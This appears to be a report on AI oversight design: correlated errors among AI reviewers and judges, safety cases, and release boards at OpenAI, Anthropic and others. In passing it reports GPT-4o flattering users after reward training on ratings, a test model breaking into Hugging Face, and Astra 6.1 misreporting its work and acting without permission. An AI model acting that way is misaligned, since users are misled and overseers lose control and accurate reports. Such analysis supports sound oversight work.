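If either reviewer can block on its own, fewer violations get through, but more acceptable content is wrongly blocked. Requiring both to agree before blocking has the opposite effect, much as Anthropic's slower second stage released most of what its fast filter had flagged. A company that says only that it has "added a second check" therefore hasn't said whether its product became stricter or more lenient.

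For 10,000 answers of which 1% are violations, an independent second reviewer that may block on its own catches 9 more violations and wrongly blocks 194 more answers. If ρ is 0.5, it catches 4.5 more violations and wrongly blocks 97 more answers. Both cases add about 22 wrongful blocks for each extra violation caught. The company could also catch more violations by lowering the existing reviewer's threshold, which would wrongly block more answers too. A second model is worth considering only if it adds fewer wrongful blocks per extra violation caught than lowering the threshold would.

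### How often models make the same mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measures shared errors with a statistic called CAPA, which removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of the questions, because both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, CAPA is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. In this simple case, CAPA equals ρ. The full version also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer.

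Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers. They also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. This is partly because good judges resemble good models, but for every judge some of the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. A reviewer from the same family as the chatbot it screens may have a similar weakness.

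A more direct measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that pairs of the 71 models on one public leaderboard did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company.

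These were exam questions, and the models are now old. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a task closer to a reviewer's work. Nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of statements by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By a formula from survey statistics, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Kohli calculates that about 0.02% would have been wrong if the models' errors had been independent.

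In Kohli's formula, the number of equivalent votes approaches 1/0.39, or about 2.6, as the number of models grows, and never exceeds it. A company that keeps adding similar reviewers to check one another will soon pay for models that add almost no new information. Human panels were roughly twice as independent, although that estimate treats the people who labeled the cases as interchangeable.

The problem seems to persist in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time on a general test, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. On a set of safety preferences, the correlation was 0.60. A majority vote of the three was right in 68% of those cases, no better than their average individual accuracy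 of 71%. Across all six leading models in the study, including three from Google, judges from different providers were about as correlated (0.42) as Google's were with each other (0.40). Choosing a second reviewer from a different provider may therefore achieve very little.

If the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.60, adding a second reviewer that also misses 10% of violations would reduce the share that go uncaught from 10% to 6.4%. That is a real improvement, but independent errors would reduce it to 1%. Hossain and colleagues warn against applying their estimates to other models or tasks, and choosing between two answers is a different task from applying a policy, so a company has to measure the correlation for its own pair of reviewers.

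Their results also suggest looking for a better partner among small open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. These models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. At that correlation, if the second reviewer missed 34% of violations, roughly the small models' error rate in the study, the pair would miss about 4.4%. A poor reviewer that makes different errors could thus catch more of the existing reviewer's misses than an excellent one that makes similar errors. If the second reviewer also wrongly flagged 34% of acceptable answers, its flags would have to go to a person or another test before anything was blocked.

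In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) modelled oversight as a game between a weaker model and the stronger model it oversees. They found that the overseer's chance of success fell as the gap in ability widened.

Shared errors also distort measurement. Suppose a company's existing reviewer misses 10 of 100 true violations, and the company uses a second model instead of people to label them. If that model also misses 10 and ρ is 0.5, it recognises 90 violations, including only 4.5 of the existing reviewer's misses. The company would conclude that its reviewer misses 5% of violations, half the true rate. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating every pair of judge and judged model against correct answers. A second model also cannot replace most of the human labels if it is no more capable than the reviewer it evaluates. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner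 and colleagues that, in this case, statistical correction can at most halve the number of correct labels needed.

### Ways to end the chain

The simplest way to end the chain of models checking models is a fixed rule that the software enforces whatever the reviewer decides. For example, an agent's software can refuse any payment above a set amount or any deletion outside one folder. Engineers can test such a rule thoroughly, and it doesn't depend on interpreting anyone's intentions. A person occasionally has to reconsider the rule when the product changes. Fixed rules can't cover every case, though, because no spending limit or list of folders can determine whether an answer encourages self-harm.

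For those judgements, people can label a random sample of the cases the reviewer passed. People make mistakes too, but they can find violations that every model misses, which comparing models can't reveal.

A reviewer built on different data is harder to obtain than it sounds. Hossain and colleagues tested judges on general questions and found that, in their main set, pairs of judges with different styles of instructions shared as many errors as pairs with the same style. Goel and colleagues found early signs that a different model architecture may not be enough either. A small classifier trained on the company's own incidents might make a better partner for a large model that reads the policy, but none of these studies tested that combination.

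Two reviewers that examine the same cases and report when they disagree are the equivalent of Hurwicz's circle of guards. Hurwicz assumed that watching a guard keeps him honest. But two models can monitor each other perfectly and still agree on the same mistake, and adding more similar models to the circle may not expose it.

Disagreements between the reviewers still help to find missed violations. In the example with 10,000 answers and a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer would flag about 102 answers that the existing reviewer had passed, and 4.5 of them would be violations. A person who checked them would find roughly one violation in every 23 answers, compared with one in 971 in a random sample of passed answers. Both reviewers would pass the other 5.5 violations that the existing reviewer missed, so the company should keep some of its labelling budget for the random sample.

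The chain can also end with a party that bears the loss, as it does with Hurwicz's voters, because such a party needs no overseer to make it care about the result. A business customer that pays for its chatbot's mistakes has a reason to test the supplier's reviewer and can cancel the contract. An individual user usually bears the loss but lacks that power. Neither will react to a violation that goes unnoticed, so this solution depends on somebody disclosing the errors.

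### Separate models and separate interests

Some proposals focus more on who controls the checkers than on how many there are. Emre Kazim, co-chief executive of the AI governance company Holistic AI, argues in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026) that a separate AI system should monitor another AI's decisions continuously, with logs that people can inspect and actions they can reverse. People would write the rules, set the thresholds, design the escalation paths and answer for failures. His main reason is speed, because a person who reviews a fraud system's decisions afterwards can explain a failure but cannot stop it.

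This division of labour is sensible, and it fits the evidence that people are poor at approving one case after another. But Kazim sells in this market, recommends that companies invest in such tools, and gives no error rates for them. He also assumes that one AI system watching another is independent of it, which the studies of shared errors contradict. He dismisses sampled audits as no real oversight of such fast systems. Audits are too slow to stop an individual violation, but his standard-setters need them to know whether the monitoring system works.

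In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) objects instead that the company being judged controls the judge. He argues that a football team that referees its own match is not refereeing at all. He would move the judgement function outside the AI provider, connect it to the running system so that it can examine more than published results, and open it to inspection by outside authorities. He has a point about access, since regulators now depend on what providers choose to report. But his claim that internal oversight is incoherent goes too far, because an internal check can find real errors even when the provider remains free to ignore them. His argument is also conceptual, and he reports no test of the proposed system.

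Moving the judge outside the company removes a conflict of interest, but it does nothing about shared errors. An outside body that runs a similar model will probably pass many of the same violations. Conversely, a very different model may catch them and make no difference if the product team can switch it off before a launch. A company needs to ask about both kinds of independence, and a single purchase will seldom provide them. (Outside assessors are a separate matter from an outside model.)

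Laux recommends "institutionalised distrust" for human overseers in public institutions, and the same approach could be used to organise checks on the reviewer. His principles include limited terms, stated reasons, collective decisions, limited powers, accountability through courts and appeals, and transparency. These can conflict. For example, rotating auditors makes it harder for a company to win them over, but new auditors know less about its systems. Laux also observes that two people gain little from pooling their judgements, and suggests adding a third where accuracy is the aim.

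Applied to a reviewer, Laux's approach would limit how long one team may audit it, require written reasons for changing a threshold, and let affected users contest the result. These measures make it more likely that someone with different interests will notice a failure, without requiring a perfect overseer at the top. Laux proposes these principles but does not test them. The advice about a third member does not apply to models, because a third similar model adds little.

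### Four questions before adding a second reviewer

The company should first ask what information the second reviewer would have that the existing one lacks, such as whether a code repository is public or the earlier messages in a conversation. If the existing reviewer could use that information too, providing it may be cheaper than adding a second model. Anthropic improved its reviewer largely in this way after Apollo's pilot. A second model given the same policy and the same text has no new information, and it can't catch a bad rule in that policy even if it was trained differently.

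The company should then measure how many of the existing reviewer's misses the second model catches, because the second model's overall accuracy doesn't show this. It can collect violations that the existing reviewer passed and count how many the second model blocks. If the second model blocks 45 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 36% to 55%. If the existing reviewer misses 10% of violations, people must label about 1,000 violations to find 100 misses. Labeling only 100 violations would yield about ten misses, and if the second model caught five of them, the interval would run from 24% to 76%.

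The company should also break these results down by type of violation. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct labels on selected cases to imitate a weakness shared by some of the judges. The average correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, but their majority decisions became less reliable. Models can therefore fail together on a group of cases even when their average correlation is low.

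Besides the price of running the model, a second reviewer adds wrongful blocks and delay. With the losses used earlier, 1,000 for a missed violation and 10 for a wrongful block, the second reviewer in the example with ρ = 0.5 prevents losses of 4,500 and causes losses of 970, a net gain of 3,530 per 10,000 answers. It is therefore worth having only if it costs less than about 0.35 per answer, on a scale where a human review costs 2. If the company instead sends the 102 disputed answers to a person who misses 20% of violations and wrongly blocks 5% of acceptable cases, the gain is about 3,350, with 5 extra wrongful blocks instead of 97. However, disputed cases are likely to be hard, and if that person misses 86% of the violations, the gain falls to less than 400.

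Someone also has to audit the second reviewer. The risk function can test it in the same way as the existing one, but should also record how many violations only the second reviewer caught. The company should set a minimum for this count in advance. If the count is still below the minimum after a fair trial, the company should switch the second reviewer off and spend the money on labelling.

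## Judging a proposed safety mechanism before a product is released

A product team might propose a safety mechanism such as a second reviewer, a new classifier, a stricter threshold or a screen that directs distressed users to a helpline. Someone has to decide before release whether the mechanism is good enough, and that person often knows only what the team chose to write down. The company should therefore decide in advance what a proposal must contain.

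### What the proposer should submit

Suppose a health chatbot holds 10 million conversations a month. In 0.05% of them, or 5,000, it tells a user to stop taking prescribed medication, which the policy forbids. A keyword filter catches some of these answers, and the team wants to replace it with an automated reviewer. For simplicity, each conversation counts as one case. The team's file could look like this:

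| Part of the file | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Harm addressed | Users stop necessary treatment on the chatbot's advice |
| Claim | The reviewer misses at most 15% of violations and wrongly blocks at most 0.2% of acceptable conversations |
| Test evidence | Results on a held-out set that the risk function keeps, with the number and origin of the cases |
| Comparison with present practice | On the same cases, the keyword filter misses 40% and wrongly blocks 0.1% |
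| Residual risk | About 750 misses a month, perhaps more if the reviewer does worse in languages that nobody has tested |
| Effects on legitimate users | About 20,000 wrongful blocks a month, many affecting patients who ask about side effects |
| Failure plan | If the reviewer stops working, the engineer on duty switches back to the keyword filter within an hour |
| Owner | A named manager and a deputy |
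| Expiry date | Six months after launch, or the next change of model or policy if that comes sooner |

A test has to be able to contradict the claim. Almost any result would be consistent with "The reviewer makes the chatbot safer", but a miss rate of 25% would clearly refute the entry above.

The new reviewer's 15% miss rate is an improvement on the filter's 40%, though it may sound poor on its own. The reviewer would prevent 1,250 misses a month but add about 10,000 wrongful blocks, or eight for each miss prevented. Those blocks can also do harm. A patient who gets no answer about a side effect may stop taking the medicine, and a team that has spent months trying to prevent dangerous advice can easily overlook that patient.

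When the approval of an automated ethics reviewer expires, its owner should have to submit new evidence while the reviewer keeps running. A company can switch off an ordinary feature if its approval lapses, but switching off a safeguard would leave users less protected.

### Building a safety case

A team can fill in all nine entries without showing that the product is safe enough, because a list does not explain how the evidence supports that claim. A safety case explains this through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy. Under the British Ministry of Defence's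 definition, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts, a safety case covers only "a given application in a given environment", so a case for an adult health chatbot does not cover a version for teenagers.

The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out how to prepare one. The principles concern misuse safeguards, which stop users from obtaining harmful information or actions from a model, but the five steps suit other reviewers as well:

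1. Turn the policy into a requirement. "Users may not do this" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from doing this", with the assumptions and the kind of user stated.
2. Describe the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Collect evidence that they work, and have outsiders either produce some of it or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
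5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the requirement. The institute also sees value in letting outsiders criticise the justification and in publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete argument for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help an inexperienced person cause large-scale harm. The developer claims that, with the safeguards, the assistant does not raise expected harm above a threshold *T*. *T* is a number because nobody can test a claim that a risk is merely "low".

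The argument divides this claim into four smaller ones. The first is that the assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known route. The second is that the tests do not overstate how well the safeguards work. The third is that the developer can correct a problem within a month of noticing it, and that the risk stays below *T* during that month. The fourth is that the safeguards stay in place for as long as the product does. If any of these is false, the main claim loses its support, however good the evidence for the others.

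Each smaller claim then needs evidence. To show that the tests do not overstate how well the safeguards work, the developer relies on a red team, a group of people who try to get past the safeguards. Its members are at least as competent and well resourced as the novices. They earn large sums when they succeed, and they own no shares in the company, because a shareholder could lose money by finding a serious fault.

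The evidence also has to include a comparison with a world in which the assistant does not exist. Clymer and colleagues calculate the yearly risk in each situation as

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after a person has invested time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to invest. Safeguards lower the risk by making each attempt take longer, so that more people run out of time or patience.

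Suppose there are 100 attempts a year. On average, 1 would succeed without the assistant, 3 with an unprotected assistant and 1.2 with a protected one. The safeguards prevent 1.8 of the 3 successes expected with an unprotected assistant, but the released product still adds 0.2 successes a year to the 1 expected without it. The developer therefore has to compare 0.2 × *D* with *T*.

In the last part, challenge, someone outside the team looks for circumstances that would make each smaller claim false. That person should also redo the calculations. The printed formula for the world without the assistant appears to contain a mistake, since it uses the success rates for the unprotected assistant. With these numbers, it gives 1.2 − 3, which would imply that releasing the product *reduces* harm.

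Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to reach *T*, so reacting within a month is soon enough. They concede that a month would be too long for harms that a user can cause within days, and that the inputs to their model are highly uncertain. A sceptic could add that several branches of the argument rest only on "expert assessment", including those that supply the estimates for the risk model.

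Reaction time matters for the medication reviewer too. Suppose the team claims that no more than 1,000 violations a month will reach users, and expects 750, which leaves a margin of 250. If the reviewer failed and passed everything, about 142 extra violations a day would get through and use up the margin in less than two days, so a promise to fix faults within a month would not support the claim. Returning to the keyword filter would give the team about six days, because the filter misses about 42 more violations a day than the reviewer does, but only if somebody noticed the failure promptly.

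### Choosing between two designs

The team may also offer a stricter design, Design A, which misses only 5% of violations but wrongly blocks 2% of acceptable conversations. Design B is the reviewer in the file above.

| | Misses a month | Wrongful blocks a month |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 2,000 | 9,995 |
| Design A | 250 | 199,900 |
| Design B | 750 | 19,990 |

Choosing A over B prevents 500 misses and causes 179,910 additional wrongful blocks, or about 360 for each miss prevented. Someone who favours A could truthfully cite a much lower figure, about 109, by comparing A with the keyword filter instead. But B achieves most of the same improvement over the filter with only eight extra wrongful blocks for each miss prevented. A board should therefore compare each design with the best alternative as well as with present practice.

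Tests can measure the two error rates and the prevalence of violations. Prevalence has a large effect. If 0.5% of conversations were violations, A would make about 36 extra wrongful blocks for each miss it prevented, instead of 360. Follow-up research could estimate how many people act on the dangerous advice and how many wrongly blocked patients then ask a doctor.

The board has to make a value judgement about how many patients should go without a useful answer to spare one patient a dangerous one, because no test can determine that number. If it considers a miss more than 360 times as bad as a wrongful block, it should choose A, and otherwise B. With the losses used earlier, 1,000 for a miss and 10 for a wrongful block, the total loss is about 2.25 million a month for A and 0.95 million for B. If the loss for a miss is raised to 10,000, the totals are about 4.5 million for A and 7.7 million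 for B.

Agreeing on a ratio does not settle who bears the errors. Wrongful blocks spread thinly over millions of users are a nuisance, but if most fall on people with one chronic illness, those people can no longer use the product. Some board members may reject any ratio because they think no number of annoyances can outweigh a death. They still have to choose, because A also lets 250 violations through and only withdrawing the chatbot would prevent them all.

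Engineers have no special authority on this question. The board should set the ratio, or at least a range, before it learns which design the ratio favours, and it should record its reasons. Otherwise members can choose a ratio to justify the design they already prefer.

A board that finds A and B about equally good should ask for a third option. Suppose the two designs are the same model with different thresholds, so that A blocks everything that B blocks. The company could block whatever B blocks and have people review the other 180,410 cases that A flags. If those people miss 20% of violations and wrongly block 5% of acceptable cases, the product would have 350 misses and about 29,000 wrongful blocks a month. If each review counts as 2, this arrangement has the lowest total when a miss counts as between about 1,130 and 13,500. It would need about 90 full-time staff, each checking 100 cases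 a day, and users would have to wait for their answers. Most of the benefit would disappear if the staff performed like Anthropic's testers.

### How OpenAI released a sycophantic model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in tests, but some of OpenAI's experts had vague doubts about it. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The update was not a safety mechanism, but people who review safety mechanisms also have to weigh good test results against vague doubts.

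According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

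The tests before launch gave little warning. Evaluations on stored data sets generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares users' reactions to the old and new versions, the small share of users given the new one seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted the Spec.

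Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some worried more about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update based on these impressions alone. It released the update because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

Users' approval was particularly weak evidence. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings, and its A/B tests count thumbs-up ratings too. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. The expert testers judged the update by a different standard, so their doubts were stronger evidence than their vagueness suggested.

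The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days affected many people.

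OpenAI promised that problems with deception, reliability or personality could in future block a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough measure or a qualitative judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned a trial phase for volunteers. It said it would explain known limitations even for small updates.

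OpenAI described one occasion on which the doubts were right but did not report how often testers had similar doubts about models that turned out well, so the episode does not prove that a company should stop whenever an expert feels uneasy. A workable rule is to delay the launch for a few days after an unexplained objection. During that time, the objector collects examples of the new version's answers, and other people compare them with the old version's without knowing which is which. If the company records each objection and what happened afterwards, it can learn how much weight such objections deserve.

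OpenAI's framework for severe risks, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), would not have caught the problem either. Published nine days before the rollout began, it tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. It prioritizes risks that meet several criteria, including being severe and measurable. Sycophancy was not on any of its lists, and the release process had no measure of it.

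### Who reviews what at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides responsibility for decisions about severe risks among three groups. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

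In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting this framework. During testing, an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the old text dates from December 2023. The new version was to combine the safeguards for training and deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still applied the existing framework, and the company does not appear to have published the new one by the end of November. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness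 team in July, and the company replied that the team remains.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

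Several senior managers would review the document, and each would have a veto. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist among them. The managers in charge of a training run would be responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews.

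Each reviewer has a veto, so one unconvinced manager can stop a training run, whereas the Safety Advisory Group can only recommend. However, all the managers IT之家 lists work for the company that wants the model, and they may all read the same document by the same team. Several vetoes add little if nobody has independent evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They therefore give nobody a veto over a product release.

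OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research in isolated environments, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment to customers. Before moving to the next stage, a model has to pass a safety review in which OpenAI assesses both the model and its safeguards. The company writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee.

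The word "may" leaves it unclear which cases go to either body. A company that copies the three stages should write down who decides at each one and which cases must be escalated. For the health chatbot, the product's risk lead might approve a test among employees, while any public release would go to the management review group.

OpenAI wants other companies to face similar reviews. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes a set capability limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they left open how to enforce the limits and what part governments might play.

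### Approving, attaching conditions, running a trial or refusing

OpenAI described its choice in April 2025 as one between launching the update and withholding it. Reviewers usually have more options than that.

If the board approves design B outright, it accepts about 750 misses and 20,000 wrongful blocks a month until the expiry date, and the minutes should record those numbers. The board can also approve B with conditions. "Improve performance in Spanish" is a poor condition because nobody can tell when the team has met it. A better condition has a deadline, someone to check it and a consequence. For example, the board could require the risk function to test the reviewer on 300 violations in Spanish by 1 March and return Spanish conversations to the keyword filter if the reviewer misses more than 20%.

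A limited trial suits a proposal whose effects on users are uncertain. If B handles 1% of conversations for a month, it will review about 100,000 and wrongly block about 200, which is enough to learn who complains and why. But those conversations will contain only about 50 violations, of which B should miss seven or eight, so the trial cannot replace a proper test of the miss rate. The company can also run B silently on all conversations while the keyword filter continues to decide. People then label a sample of the conversations on which the two disagree. B's mistakes do not affect users during a silent run, but the company learns nothing about how users would react to its blocks.

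Any trial needs a stopping rule that specifies in advance what result will end it. For B, the board might end the trial if the audited wrongful-block rate exceeds 0.4%, or if a missed violation leads to a serious injury. AI developers have adopted such rules on a much larger scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards prove insufficient.

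A decision not to release a model can be temporary. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but hoped to train the same base model further for later releases. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said that, compared with its predecessor, the model was more often dishonest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. The cancellation is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 promise to let bad behaviour block a launch, although Jain's explanation does not show that the promise caused it.

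Rejecting a safety mechanism, unlike rejecting a product, leaves the existing risk in place. If the board rejects B and the chatbot keeps running with the keyword filter, users receive 1,250 more dangerous answers a month than they would with B. A board that finds both B and the filter unacceptable has to suspend the chatbot's medical advice or the whole product, if it has that power. When a board rejects a mechanism, it should therefore state what will protect users in the meantime, which claim failed and what new evidence would justify another application.

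### Signs of a weak review

If all the evidence comes from the proposer, reviewers see only the cases it thought of and the results it chose to keep. OpenAI's proposal for capability limits has this weakness. It would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity scores, but InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code. A smaller company can at least have its risk team rerun the proposer's tests and add its own cases.

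Reviewers can easily spot a missing comparison when a file contains only one set of error rates. It is harder for them to notice that the proposer has compared the design with a convenient rival, as the advocate of design A did with the keyword filter. They should ask which other designs the team tried and why it dropped them.

A small sample is another warning sign. With 100 test violations, the 95% intervals for the two miss rates would overlap, at about 2% to 11% for A and 9% to 23% for B.

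Without a stopping rule, a team can decide what counts as failure after seeing the results, and will seldom find a failure. Reviewers should be wary of phrases such as "we will monitor the situation" unless the file also includes a number, a date and the name of the person who will act.

A proposal can avoid all these faults and still miss the harm that matters. None of OpenAI's formal release tests could have clearly revealed the sycophancy in the April 2025 GPT-4o update. OpenAI also compared the update with the existing version among real users, but a larger test of the same kind would probably have produced the same favourable result. For every harm in the file, the reviewers should ask which test result would differ if the harm were present.

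## Setting up a board that can refuse a release

A board that finds the evidence for a release inadequate may still be unable to stop it. Its power depends on five choices the company makes when it creates the board: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources. All five matter. For example, a legal right to refuse a release is useless if nobody tells the board about the release in time.

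A company can give the power to refuse a release to a safety committee of directors or to an ethics board. OpenAI chose a committee, and Meta created an outside board to rule on users' posts. Anthropic set up a trust that appoints most of its directors.

### Responsibilities that the company cannot narrow

If a board's job is to "advise on ethical questions", the company decides which questions to ask it. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for police, had an outside ethics board that advised it on AI and policing technology. In 2022 it asked the board about a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would use only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board advised against the trial by a two-to-one majority. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones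 for schools. It had not consulted the board about this much broader use. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

Axon never asked its board about the schools, so a binding vote on the police trial would not have covered them. A charter should therefore list the decisions that need the board's approval. It should also require the company to return to the board before reviving a refused proposal for different users or in a different setting. If the board refuses a version of the health chatbot for teenagers, the product team should not be able to launch a "homework assistant" that answers the same medical questions.

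The list of decisions that need the board's approval has to be short. At an hour each, Meta's roughly 1,800 monthly reviews would occupy about eleven people full-time. A part-time board could reasonably decide on the first release of each new model, any product for minors, and any change that removes or weakens a safeguard. The management review group could decide the rest, as long as the board receives a list of those decisions and can reopen any of them.

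In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public mission as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for not objecting to the change. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety and security in both the development and deployment of models. It can require safeguards, and it can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

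The power to go beyond the thresholds matters because thresholds cover only the risks somebody thought to list. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's lists did not include sycophancy. *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, as including effects on users' mental health in the committee's job, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

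The limits of the committee's remit are less clear. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the company has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". The campaign also asks what the committee knew before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the fault and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The attack followed within a week. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier incidents.

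A board that could only halt releases would not have prevented the attack, because the models were still in testing. If a company runs dangerous tests, the board's charter should let the board stop tests as well as releases, and specify which kinds of incident staff must report to the board within a day.

The charter should also name the rules that the board enforces. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law, and with the EU's code of practice. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework is narrower than the older Preparedness Framework. It applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases to customers, and it does not give the Safety Advisory Group the job of judging whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI kept the older framework in force, so the new one may be only a legal minimum. But breaking the new framework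 can bring penalties under SB 53, and a committee that objects to a breach of only the older one may be unable to invoke those penalties.

### A legal structure that binds the company

A board of employees gets information easily because its members know the company, but managers can dissolve it or dismiss its members. An outside board is harder for managers to control but slower to find out what is happening. Its legal power usually comes from a contract or from special shares. If the company breaks the contract, courts normally award compensation and only in exceptional cases order the company to do what it promised. Rights that belong to a class of shares are easier to enforce.

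Meta's Oversight Board relies on a contract. Its members work for a separate company, which a trust finances. Meta paid the trust several years in advance, so Meta cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting next year's budget. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on whether individual posts on Facebook and Instagram stay up, but it can reject the Board's policy recommendations.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust relies on shares. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the arrangement when the company listed on the stock market in November 2026. The trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, and it was designed for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

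The trust's four directors can outvote the founders' three if they all vote together. If one of them sides with the founders' directors, the trust's side loses by four votes to three. The trust itself has no vote on the board. It can replace a director whose judgement it no longer accepts, but by then the company may have released the model.

The prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. So a trust can control most of a board's seats without any guarantee that release decisions will reach the board.

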